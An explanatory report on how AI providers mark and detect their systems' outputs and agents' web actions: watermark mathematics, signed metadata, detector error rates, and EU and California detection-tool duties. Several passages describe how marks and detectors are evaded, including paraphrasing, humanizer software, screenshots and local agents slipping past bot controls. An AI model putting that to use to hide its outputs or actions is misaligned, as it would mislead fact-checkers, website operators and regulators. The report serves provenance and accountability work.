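# Duties of AI developers to help outsiders recognize their systems' outputs and actions

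## What do outsiders need to recognize, and who could help them?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video. AI agents act on someone's behalf, for example by browsing websites, filling in forms and buying things. People who encounter these outputs and actions often cannot tell that an AI system was involved, or whose system it was. A recognition duty is an obligation to make a system's outputs or actions identifiable to outsiders. An outsider is anyone other than the developer and its customer, such as a reader, journalist, website operator, researcher or regulator.

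Duties of this sort are new. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains who has which duties. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system for its own purposes, though the Act excludes people who use one privately. Both have duties, but much of what outsiders need can come only from the provider.

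### A suspicious text and a fast visitor

Suppose a fact-checker receives an allegedly leaked health ministry memo that is spreading online. The prose is smooth, and nobody will vouch for it. Suppose also that the operator of a flight-booking site watches a visitor fill in a passenger form. The letters arrive a millisecond or two apart, and the mouse pointer appears on the button at the moment of the click without ever crossing the page.

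For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built mock booking, shopping and forum sites and logged how seven browsing agents and 56 students used them. Meta's agent Manus averaged 1.39 milliseconds between keystrokes, and none of the agents moved the pointer between clicks.

The fact-checker has a piece of content to examine, while the operator is watching an agent's conduct on a website. People copy, crop and translate content and paste it into other documents, so evidence of its origin has to survive inside the content or stay attached to it. Conduct happens in a live exchange between the agent's software and the website's server. The operator can ask for proof of identity during the exchange, but has to decide within seconds and afterwards has only logs. Posting a comment on a forum involves both conduct and content, because the agent acts on the forum's server and leaves a text behind,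 but the forum's readers see only the text.

Both the fact-checker and the operator would probably say that they want to know "if it was AI". That phrase runs together four questions:

- Was an AI system involved?
- Which provider's system was it?
- Who was using it?
- Was that use permitted?

Outsiders may know that an AI helped produce a memo, and which company's AI it was, without knowing whether the memo is genuine. A ministry official might have written it in Polish and had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translate it, or a prankster might have had Claude write a fake.

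### What the signals are

A machine-readable mark is a signal, in or attached to content, that software can read and people normally do not notice. For text, the usual mark is a watermark, which is a pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and…". The model could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and it hardly matters which. Normally a random number determines such choices. With watermarking, a secret key and the few preceding words determine them instead. Over a long enough passage, these choices form a pattern that only a holder of the key can test for.

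Files such as images can carry signed metadata, a small note recording which system made or processed the file. The main standard is C2PA, also known as Content Credentials. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a digital signature from the exact contents of the note, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. The check fails if somebody alters the note or signs it with a different key. The weakness of this method is that the note can be separated from the image. A screenshot, for example, doesn't include the note.

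A detection tool is a web page, program or online service that reports whether content carries a provider's mark. If it has an API, which lets other software query it, a newsroom can check a thousand texts overnight without anyone pasting them in.

A system's actions leave different traces from its outputs. To open a web page, a browser or AI agent sends the site's server a request, which is a short message that names the page and includes headers, or labelled lines of extra information. One header, the user-agent string, names the requesting software, but any sender can put any name there. A signed request adds headers containing a digital signature, which the website checks against a published key. Web Bot Auth is the draft internet standard for signing requests from bots and AI agents this way.

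| Signal | Was an AI involved? | Which provider's system? | Who was using it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Probably, if the test finds it | Yes, the provider whose key fits | No |
| Signed metadata | Yes, if still attached | Yes, if the note names it | Not usually |
| Writing style | Often | Sometimes | No |
| User-agent string | Only if the sender is honest | Only if the sender is honest | No |
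| Signed request | It shows automated software, which need not be AI | It shows which web address published the key | No |
| Typing and mouse behaviour | Often | Sometimes, for agents already studied | No |

Outsiders cannot tell from these signals alone whether the use was permitted. That depends on rules they already have or must look up, such as a magazine's submission policy, a university's code or a website's terms. Meunier and Major (2026) state in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current draft of the signing protocol, that even a valid signature doesn't reveal the agent's operator, or show that the agent is harmless and has permission for what it requests. Watermarks have similar limits. Anthropic says its own watermark contains nothing that identifies a user or organization and cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

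### Why the provider's help matters

Testing for a text watermark requires the secret key that produced it. An outsider therefore needs the provider to run the test or share the key, and sharing the key widely would let others imitate the watermark. Signed metadata is much easier for outsiders to check. Once the provider has signed a file and published its public key, any program that supports C2PA can check the signature without contacting the provider.

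How easily a website can recognize an AI agent depends heavily on where the agent runs. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Manus run on cloud servers, so the company behind each controls the machines that send the requests and can sign every request. Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas run on the user's own computer. Their requests come from a home internet connection, through a browser that looks like millions of others. Their providers could still build signing into the software, but a website can't recognize these agents by the provider's servers.

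Wang and colleagues tested what happens without such cooperation. They turned on the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, and sent all seven agents to their mock site. Six finished their tasks. Cloudflare stopped some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the agents on the local machines kept working. It fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the researchers suspect the block worked because Manus identifies itself. The test covered only one free product and seven agents, but it fits the general point that websites most easily recognize agents that identify themselves.

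A provider's help is also limited when its agent is open source, because anyone who runs a copy can remove a signature from the code. Two of the seven agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open source.

### Guessing from style and behaviour

The alternative is to guess from habits of phrasing, as AI detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero do. General-purpose AI models can now do this too, and both have become very good at recognizing text written entirely by AI. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts from 24 public datasets and wrongly flagged one human text out of 9,687. (One of the researchers works at Pangram, which did equally well.) The AI models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, though some of those articles may have been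 AI-written.

Other checks support the same conclusion, with caveats. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low error rates for both commercial detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed, but much higher rates when "mixed" verdicts also count as AI use. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), detectors tuned to flag 1% of human benchmark text exceeded that rate on real web pages. The errors clustered on particular sites, possibly because page templates triggered the detectors.

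Style is a much less reliable clue when a person and an AI both worked on a text, or when someone has disguised it. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the polished versions, depending on the detector and the age of the abstract. The researchers then ran the AI-written versions through a "humanizer", software that rewrites text to evade detectors, and the detectors missed at least 96% of them. The flags on polished abstracts were correct in the sense that an AI had reworked the wording, but a university would be mistaken to treat them as proof that the student did not do the work, which again raises the question of permission.

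Identifying a text's provider from its style also works better for some providers than others. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 picked the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no model exceeded 35% on texts from eight other labs. The three strongest models mistook nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's.

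A website can also look for clues in a visitor's behaviour, but these have similar gaps. The classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated agents from humans, and from each other, almost perfectly on tasks it had seen in training. On a task it had not seen, its F1 score (which combines how many cases a classifier catches with how often its detections are right, 1 being perfect) fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding details of the browser and computer raised the score above 0.93. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, reached 100% accuracy on six agents visiting their own test site, but the F1 score was just over 0.6 after only three requests, which matters to an operator who wants to act before the booking goes through. Future agents may also learn to type and scroll more like people, and this kind of classifier cannot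 identify which agent is visiting if it was not trained on that agent.

### Missed activity and false attribution

An outsider can miss AI activity or make a false attribution, either by seeing AI where there was none or by misidentifying the system involved or its role.

People who believe a fabricated memo are harmed when a fact-checker misses it, and a booking site's human customers lose out when the site misses an agent that is hoarding seats. These harms tend to spread over many people, who may never find out. Outsiders who rely on marks can easily miss AI output, because a missing mark proves very little. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several reasons a mark may be absent: the passage may be too short, someone may have paraphrased it, a re-saved file may have lost its metadata, or the text may date from before the model supported marking.

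False attribution usually harms a specific person. In May 2026, as Desai and colleagues recount, people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether an AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The author was later cleared of misconduct. Some groups have faced a higher risk of false accusation than others. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers, though he cautions that the result may not hold for current tools.

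Mistaken attribution can also harm a company. If an outsider mistakes Kimi K3's text for Claude's, Anthropic gets the blame for another developer's output. A watermark can also mislead people even when the detection tool reads it correctly. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI mark on them. This is true of translation, because Claude chooses every word, but less likely with light proofreading, since Anthropic says a handful of corrections may be too few to register.

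Reducing a detector's false alarms tends to increase its misses, and vice versa. Even a low rate of false alarms can harm many people. Over 100,000 human-written texts, a detector that wrongly flags 0.01% produces about ten false accusations, and one that wrongly flags 1% produces a thousand. The harm from each error depends on what the outsider does next. A booking site that is unsure about a visitor can ask for one more confirmation, which does little harm if its suspicion was wrong, but a newspaper that wrongly calls a named author a fraud cannot easily undo the damage.

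### Four different duties

"Transparency" can refer to several different things that a provider may owe outsiders. One is to mark its outputs. Another is to supply a tool that detects the marks, because the fact-checker can't use a text watermark without one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, asks providers for both, and leaves visible labels on deepfakes and certain published texts to deployers. Marks and the tools to detect them may not become available at the same time. By early December 2026 anyone could use Anthropic's free checker for files, but Anthropic offered its text watermark detector only in a private preview, to regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organizations. The fact-checker could therefore apply for access, but her readers could not repeat her check.

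For actions, the corresponding duty is to identify the agent, for instance by signing its requests. A booking site that welcomes shopping assistants but not scrapers would also need to know the agent's purpose. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a separate document in which an agent's operator states its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. A signature can show who published this document, but not whether the stated purpose is true.

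European law already requires some disclosure by AI agents, at least to people. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, reports that providers must design agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. But the Commission places machine-to-machine communication outside the duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI. A clerk who chats with an agent should therefore learn what it is. If the agent instead submits a booking form that only a server processes, the site's operator may receive no disclosure.

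## How does a developer's detection tool work, and what does its answer prove?

Suppose Anthropic gives the fact-checker access to its text detector, and she pastes in the leaked memo. The detector looks only for the pattern that Anthropic's secret key would have produced, whereas Pangram analyzes the style of the prose. How much the result proves depends partly on the mathematics of that pattern and partly on facts the detector cannot measure, such as how common marked memos are.

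### How the mark gets into the words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with 200 tokens making about 150 English words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The watermarks now in use change how the software makes this draw, so a developer can add one to an existing model without retraining it, as Raschka points out in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*.

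The easiest method to follow is Gumbel-max, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, describe it in these steps:

1. The software combines the secret key with the last few tokens and computes a score *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. The scores look random, but the same key and the same preceding tokens always give the same scores.
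2. It raises each candidate's score to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave that candidate.
3. The candidate with the highest result becomes the next token, and the process starts again.

Anthropic's sentence about the cold weather can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.5, "grey" 0.4 and "damp" 0.1. The key and the preceding words give them scores of 0.62, 0.91 and 0.95. Step 2 changes these to 0.38, 0.79 and 0.60, so the model writes "grey". "Damp" had the highest score, but step 2 lowered it more because its probability was low. Across many different contexts, the model still chooses "overcast" half the time, "grey" 40% of the time and "damp" 10%, so readers notice nothing.

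### How the detector finds it

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the user's prompt. It splits the text into tokens, recomputes the score *r* of each one from the key and the tokens before it, and adds up

S = Σ −log(1 − *r*)

using natural logarithms. The word "grey", with its score of 0.91, adds 2.4 to the total. A token with a score of 0.5 would add only 0.7.

If nobody used the key to write the text, the scores of its tokens are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each token adds 1 to the total on average. The total for *n* tokens then follows a Gamma(*n*, 1) distribution, which has a mean of *n*. The detector can use this distribution to calculate how often unmarked text would reach a given total by chance.

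Marked text scores higher than unmarked text only where the model had more than one possible next token. If only one token is possible, the watermark picks it whatever its score, so it adds 1 on average, as in unmarked text. If two tokens are equally likely, the watermark picks the one with the higher score, which raises the average to 1.5. With four equally likely tokens, the average is about 2.1.

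The tokens in a marked text would average 1.4 if four-fifths of them were chosen between two equally likely options and the rest had no alternative. Unmarked text would average that high by chance about 2 times in 10 million over 200 tokens, but about 1 time in 20 over 20 tokens. The pattern is equally strong in both marked texts, but the shorter one has too few tokens for the detector to rule out chance with confidence.

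The same arithmetic explains why a watermark survives light editing. If the detector computes each token's score from that token and the four before it, replacing one token changes its score and the next four. An editor who replaces one token in 20 therefore makes about a quarter of the scores random, and the average falls from 1.4 to 1.3. Only about one in 20,000 unwatermarked texts of 200 tokens would reach that average by chance, so the watermark is still easy to detect. A paraphrase that leaves few runs of five tokens intact removes almost all the evidence.

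### How SynthID-Text differs

Anthropic says that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a knockout tournament between candidate tokens. The key and the last four tokens determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1 in each round.

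In a tournament with three rounds, the software draws eight tokens according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It pairs them at random and keeps the token with the higher first-round score in each pair, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the four winners and compares their second-round scores, and chooses between the last two by their third-round scores. The final winner becomes the next token. Google's researchers generally used 30 rounds in their experiments. Drawing tokens for that many rounds would take over a billion draws, but software can calculate the tournament's effect on the probabilities without making them all.

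The simplest detector averages all the 0s and 1s assigned to a text's tokens. In unmarked text these behave like coin tosses, so the average should be close to 0.5. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives the standard deviation as √(1/(4*mn*)) for *m* rounds and *n* tokens, which is about 0.0065 for 30 rounds and 200 tokens. An average of 0.52 would then be about three standard deviations too high. By chance, roughly one in 1,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

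Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text detected more marked texts than Gumbel-max at the same length, especially when the model had little choice of words. The later rounds of SynthID-Text's word selection carry less evidence because the earlier rounds have already narrowed the choice. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that giving the earlier rounds more weight improves detection.

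But the better scoring methods make the false positive rate harder to calculate. No simple formula describes how the weighted score behaves on unmarked text, according to *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025). Google's paper also proposes a trained classifier as a detector, but this has no guaranteed false positive rate, according to *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival method from Meta. A provider using either method would have to estimate the rate by running it on a large and varied collection of unmarked text. Anthropic has not said which settings it uses.

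OpenAI built its own method, textGrain. According to OpenAI's *Provenance signals in content processed by OpenAI tools*, the software prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities for the next token, which average out to the originals. It uses the key to select one version, then draws the token from that version at random.

Watermarking does not seem to make responses much worse for users. When Google served watermarked text to some Gemini users, the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). They found no measurable effect on prose. On code, one model's share of correct programs fell by about 3 percentage points, while the other's did not fall.

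### Marks in images, audio and files

An image watermark consists of faint changes to the pixels across a picture, and an audio watermark of inaudible changes to the sound. Developers commonly train two neural networks together, one to add the changes and one to find them after someone crops or compresses the file. A detector can sometimes also show where in a file the watermark is. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) presents a method that identifies which sections of a speech recording are watermarked, which would help if somebody had spliced a cloned voice into a genuine interview.

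Signed metadata names the tool that made a file and includes a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. To check the file, a program recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks up the signer on a list of trusted signers, none of which involves statistics. C2PA (2025) also describes a trust list for time-stamping services, which vouch for when a file was signed.

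In 2024 OpenAI argued that signed metadata has no false positives because of the cryptographic signature. That is true of the signature as long as the private key stays secret, but people can still misread the metadata. Cameras and photo editors also attach signed metadata called Content Credentials, so its presence does not prove that an image is AI-generated. Anthropic also signs files that Claude has only processed, so a genuine photo could carry a Claude credential because the photographer had Claude convert it to another format.

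Anthropic's free checker for these credentials, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, runs in the user's browser, so the file never leaves the device.

OpenAI combines metadata and watermarks for images because each makes up for a weakness of the other. Metadata can hold more detail, but OpenAI notes that uploads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can remove it. A watermark holds less information but is harder to lose by accident.

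### Keeping records instead of marks

A provider could also keep a copy of everything its system produces and search for matches. This needs no change to the output, so it could work for code, where watermarks do badly. But Dathathri and colleagues point out that it means storing every interaction, which raises privacy concerns. A match also proves little if the text is short, because many people have independently written phrases like "Thank you for your email".

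Storing fingerprints would reduce the privacy problem. A fingerprint is a compact code for a file that stays the same, or nearly the same, when someone resizes or slightly alters the file. Microsoft's PhotoDNA uses fingerprints to find copies of known child abuse images. Fernandez calls this copy detection. It finds only content that somebody has already recorded, so an AI provider would have to fingerprint each output as its system produced it.

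| Method | Copying | Screenshot | Re-saving or conversion | Heavy editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Survives | Survives if someone transcribes the words | Survives | Paraphrase or translation often removes it |
| Image watermark | Survives | Often survives | Often survives, though compression weakens it | Heavy cropping can remove it |
| Audio watermark | Survives | Does not apply | Often survives, though compression weakens it | Large changes or very short clips can defeat it |
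| Signed metadata | Survives if the file stays intact | Lost | Often lost | Lost or invalid, unless the editing software signs a new note |
| Log or fingerprint | Still matches | Can match if the system allows for small differences | Can match if the system allows for small differences | Depends on how loose a match the provider accepts |

### What a positive result proves

If the detector reports a watermark in the memo, the fact-checker has good evidence that Claude chose many of its words. She still can't tell whether the memo is a fake or a real one that Claude translated or heavily edited.

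She also does not know whether anyone has edited the memo since Claude produced it. Changing one figure in a long marked text affects only a few scores, so a prankster could alter the number that matters without removing the mark.

Outsiders also cannot confirm Anthropic's assurance that the watermark does not identify users, as Nemecek and colleagues note. A provider could give each customer a different key, then trace a text to a customer by checking which key matches. The text would look no different. They found no evidence that Anthropic does this, but ruling it out would require an audit of how the company manages its keys.

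### What a negative result proves

A negative result is usually much weaker evidence than a positive one, because text from Claude may carry little or no signal. For example, "2 + 2 =" has only one sensible next token, and much of a computer program is nearly as predictable. Light proofreading also leaves little signal, because Claude copies nearly every word from the original.

A detection tool can also miss a marked passage inside a longer document. Suppose someone pastes the 200-token passage from the earlier example, which averaged 1.4, into a human-written report of 1,800 tokens. The whole document then averages only 1.04, and unmarked text of the same length would score at least that high by chance about 4 times in 100. The fact-checker would do better to test the suspicious passage separately, but if she tests many passages, she should expect some to score high by chance.

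Some outputs never had a reliable watermark. Developers who build on Claude can change its temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Anthropic warns that six of its older models may not reliably watermark their text with non-default settings. OpenAI adds text watermarks to ChatGPT's output only in the EU, and business customers who use its models through the API have to turn watermarking on. A negative result from OpenAI's detector is therefore almost no evidence that a text from Chicago was written without ChatGPT.

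A negative result from one provider's detector does not rule out other providers either, because each uses its own key and often its own method. Checking them all raises the chance of a false positive. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors are independent, nearly 10% of unmarked texts will get at least one false positive.

### How often a positive result is right

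A low false positive rate does not guarantee that most positive results are correct. This rate is the share of *unmarked texts* that the detector flags. The fact-checker wants to know what share of *flagged texts* are unmarked, which also depends on how common marked texts are among those checked.

Two hypothetical newsrooms each check 10,000 texts with detectors that catch 80% of marked texts. In the first, 5% of the texts are marked and the false positive rate is 0.1%. In the second, 0.5% are marked and the false positive rate is 1%.

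| | First newsroom | Second newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| Marked texts | 500 | 50 |
| Marked texts detected | 400 | 40 |
| Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | About 10 | About 100 |
| Share of positives that are right | About 98% | About 29% |

The second newsroom would be wrong more often than right if it treated every positive result as proof. Its detector is still useful because it narrows 10,000 texts to about 140 to check more closely.

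The fact-checker is in a better position, since she did not pick the memo at random. If other evidence had already led her to think there was a 50% chance that it carried a mark, a positive result from the second newsroom's detector would raise that to about 99%. Running the detector again on the same extract would add no evidence, because it would compute the same scores. Testing a longer extract from the memo could add some.

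Providers can reduce errors by letting a detector return an inconclusive result. Google's published detector labels text "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain". Dathathri and colleagues show that a detector can reach a chosen error rate by leaving borderline texts unclassified, although users then get fewer answers.

### Which error rates are public?

In September 2026 Nemecek and colleagues wrote that no provider had disclosed how it calibrates its text detector or how often the detector errs in large-scale use. OpenAI has since published some test results. It translated 500 English prompts into the 23 other official EU languages and measured how often its detector caught the watermarked output. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 69.0% in Spanish, the best result, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. A stronger watermark improved detection in the languages where the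 detection rate was below 60%.

At these rates, if 5% of texts carried a mark, a positive result would be right about 78% of the time in Spanish and 69% in Romanian. A negative result in Romanian would only lower the chance that a text carried a mark from 5% to 3%. The rates come from OpenAI's own test, and the live detector may use a different threshold.

Differences in watermark detection between languages matter for a duty that applies across the EU. Google's researchers reported that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages, but Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in which detection was uneven across 11 languages.

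Anthropic's explainer and help article on its watermark give no error rates. Google's 2024 paper reports detection rates for small open models, while its live experiment with Gemini measured how users rated the responses.

Independent researchers have mostly had to test public versions of the methods. Nemecek and colleagues had two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, answer 500 questions using SynthID-Text. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. They used the simple average as their detector, so a weighted or trained detector might do better.

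The results on code were close to chance. Given a random pair of programs, one watermarked and one not, the detector scored the watermarked one higher only 55% to 57% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell those versions apart.

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, got worse results from another setup of the public software. It missed 24 of 30 marked texts and flagged 10 of 184 (5.4%) human-written texts that an unwatermarked AI had paraphrased. The sample is small, and the detector used the same cut-offs for texts of any length. It reported a mark if the average score was above 0.53 and "uncertain" if it was between 0.47 and 0.53. All 24 misses fell in the uncertain range. Cut-offs that took length into account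 could give quite different error rates, so these figures support the need for careful calibration more than they show how well Google's or Anthropic's detector performs.

By contrast, in an earlier study that Tamim and Khan discuss, Liang and colleagues detected 99.8% of SynthID-Text marks in unedited text but only 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. Detection rates for the same basic method therefore range from 20% to nearly 100% for unedited text. The studies used different models, prompts and detectors, any of which can change the result. A detection rate means little unless the provider also states the length and type of text, the language, the model's settings and the false positive rate.

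There is even less public evidence about the image checkers. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that errors in its tool are "rare", without a figure. For iGeeksBlog's *I tested OpenAI's image verification tool with ChatGPT and Gemini images*, a reviewer uploaded three pictures. The tool correctly recognized the two from ChatGPT and found no OpenAI signal in the one from Gemini, but three pictures are far too few to estimate an error rate.

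## What detection tools does the law require developers to offer?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union and California have required providers to mark AI outputs in a way that software can detect. California also requires providers to offer the public a free detection tool. Before August 2026, neither place required providers to offer one. The biggest difference between the two laws is that the EU's covers text, while California's covers only images, video and audio.

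### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to ensure that the outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted in the European Commission's Code of Practice. The technical methods must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Roughly, an effective method lets people recognize AI content, an interoperable one works with other companies' software, a robust one survives ordinary handling such as compression, and a reliable one is seldom wrong.

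A provider has to meet these requirements only as far as is technically feasible, and may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The standard for text is therefore highly debatable. Paraphrasing can defeat a text watermark, but a provider could reasonably argue that nobody yet knows how to do much better.

The law exempts two kinds of systems, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. The first is systems that only help with editing and do not substantially change the user's input, which would presumably include a spelling checker but not a chatbot that rewrites half a press release. The second is systems that the law authorizes for detecting or preventing crime.

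Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August had to comply immediately. Older systems had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's answers to questions about the Code. The extra four months came from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the duty began (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Many familiar products were on the market before August, so by early December the duty had applied to them for only a few days.

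According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the maximum fine for unmarked output is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The 7% maximum given in some Chinese news reports applies instead to violations of the Act's outright bans, such as the new one on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

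National authorities enforce the duty. Poland's AI office began work on 28 October and can inspect companies, order them to correct a breach or stop using a system, and impose fines. According to 凤凰网科技, it was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to finish setting up, and common European standards for marking and detection were still in draft.

### How "detectable" came to mean a detection tool

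Article 50(2) requires outputs to be "detectable" but does not mention a website, a program or an API for detecting them. On a narrow reading, it might require only that someone with the right key could find the mark. But the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, commits its signatories to giving outsiders the means of detection.

The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Providers that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate, and the Commission warns that different national authorities will assess those measures individually. The Commission also says the Code adds nothing to the Act's requirements. If so, the Act must already require some kind of detection tool. A court could still disagree, and the Code states that following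 it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

For images, audio, video and text inside files that can hold metadata, signatories must normally mark the content with both signed metadata and a watermark. The Code's drafters concluded that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for these kinds of content. A provider may use just one technique if it can prove to the authorities that one works at least as well as both. One is also enough for some physical products, mainly instructive ones, that prevent their output from leaving the device.

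Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer that someone pastes into an email, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The Code exempts "very short text" but requires a watermark on anything longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). That threshold is ambitious, since Nemecek and colleagues failed to detect most watermarked passages of that length when they tested SynthID-Text.

Providers may keep logs or fingerprints in addition to marks, but not instead of them. They may also offer detectors that look for a system's characteristic traces after someone has removed the marks. The drafters did not require these detectors because they did not consider the technology mature enough.

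Signatories also promise to keep existing metadata, where feasible, when someone feeds a marked file into their system. They promise not to sell or promote tools designed to defeat the marks. Their terms of use must forbid customers from tampering with metadata, but for open-source systems, a note in the documentation is enough.

### What the Code's detection tool must do

A signatory can offer its detection tool in one or more of these forms:

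- a public specification from which anyone can build a detector
- software that people can run themselves
- an online service with an API

The best form of detection tool depends on the type of mark. C2PA has a public specification, so a provider that signs its files with it can rely largely on existing software. An online service suits text watermarks better, because the secret key can stay on the provider's servers. The Code requires a detection method for every type of mark a provider uses, so a company that both signs and watermarks its images must offer a watermark detector as well as a metadata checker.

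The tool must be free, with one exception for small providers. If a system has fewer than a million monthly users and its detector is expensive to run, the provider may charge a reasonable fee to anyone who makes an unusually large number of requests. Even then, every signatory must give the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and universities, civil society groups and the authorities unlimited free access. A start-up could therefore charge a marketing firm that wants to scan its whole image library, but not a newspaper that wants to do the same.

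If the general public may encounter a system's output, the public must be able to use the detection tool. The interface has to suit that audience, so a bare API would not be enough for a popular image generator. A provider may limit access to the people who see the output if safeguards keep the output from spreading further, as with some professional systems. A provider may also limit detection of watermarks in free-form text to verified experts, because the results are less reliable.

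A result must indicate, as far as technically feasible, whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can also ask for a signed copy of the result, which includes a hash of the content, an identifier for the tool and the time of the check. The fact-checker's readers still could not run the text detector themselves, but a signed copy would let them confirm that it produced that result for that exact text.

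A signatory that replaces its detection tool must make sure the new one works at least as well and still recognizes older marks. If the company closes, or drops its own tool without replacing it, it must give the tool to the authorities. The company doesn't have to keep the tool available to the public, so a journalist could lose the ability to check a failed company's old images.

Until regulators recognize benchmarks, a provider can use its own documented tests to show that its marks and detectors work. Authorities can review those tests, so they may see error rates that the provider has not published.

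### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, last updated on 18 November, has 103 names for the provider half of the Code and 219 for the half on deployers' labels. Some organizations signed both, so the total is 266. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the provider half, as did the image generator company Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia.

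Amazon, Apple, xAI, Adobe, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot (the developer of Kimi K3) are not on the list. They have the same duties under Article 50(2) for any generative system they provide in the EU, and some may meet them by other means. Adobe, for example, helped found C2PA.

The number of providers on the list, 103, is a poor guide to how much AI content the Code covers. The list includes Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona, and about half of the organizations that had signed by the end of July were small or recent companies. Six large developers on the list probably matter more than the other 97 providers combined. The absence of Midjourney and ElevenLabs is also important, because Midjourney makes images and ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices, both of which are commonly used in deepfakes.

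### California's free public tool

California wrote the detection tool into the law itself. SB 942, which the legislature passed in 2024, created the California Business and Professions Code's *AI Transparency Act* (2024). It applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. A second law, AB 853, moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. From then on, each of these providers had to offer a free "AI detection tool" that would:

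- let anyone assess whether the provider's system had created or altered an image, video or audio recording
- report any information it found about the system that made the content, but nothing personal
- accept an uploaded file or a web link
- support an API, so that people could use the tool without visiting the provider's website

The tool had to be open to the public, though a provider could restrict access for security reasons.

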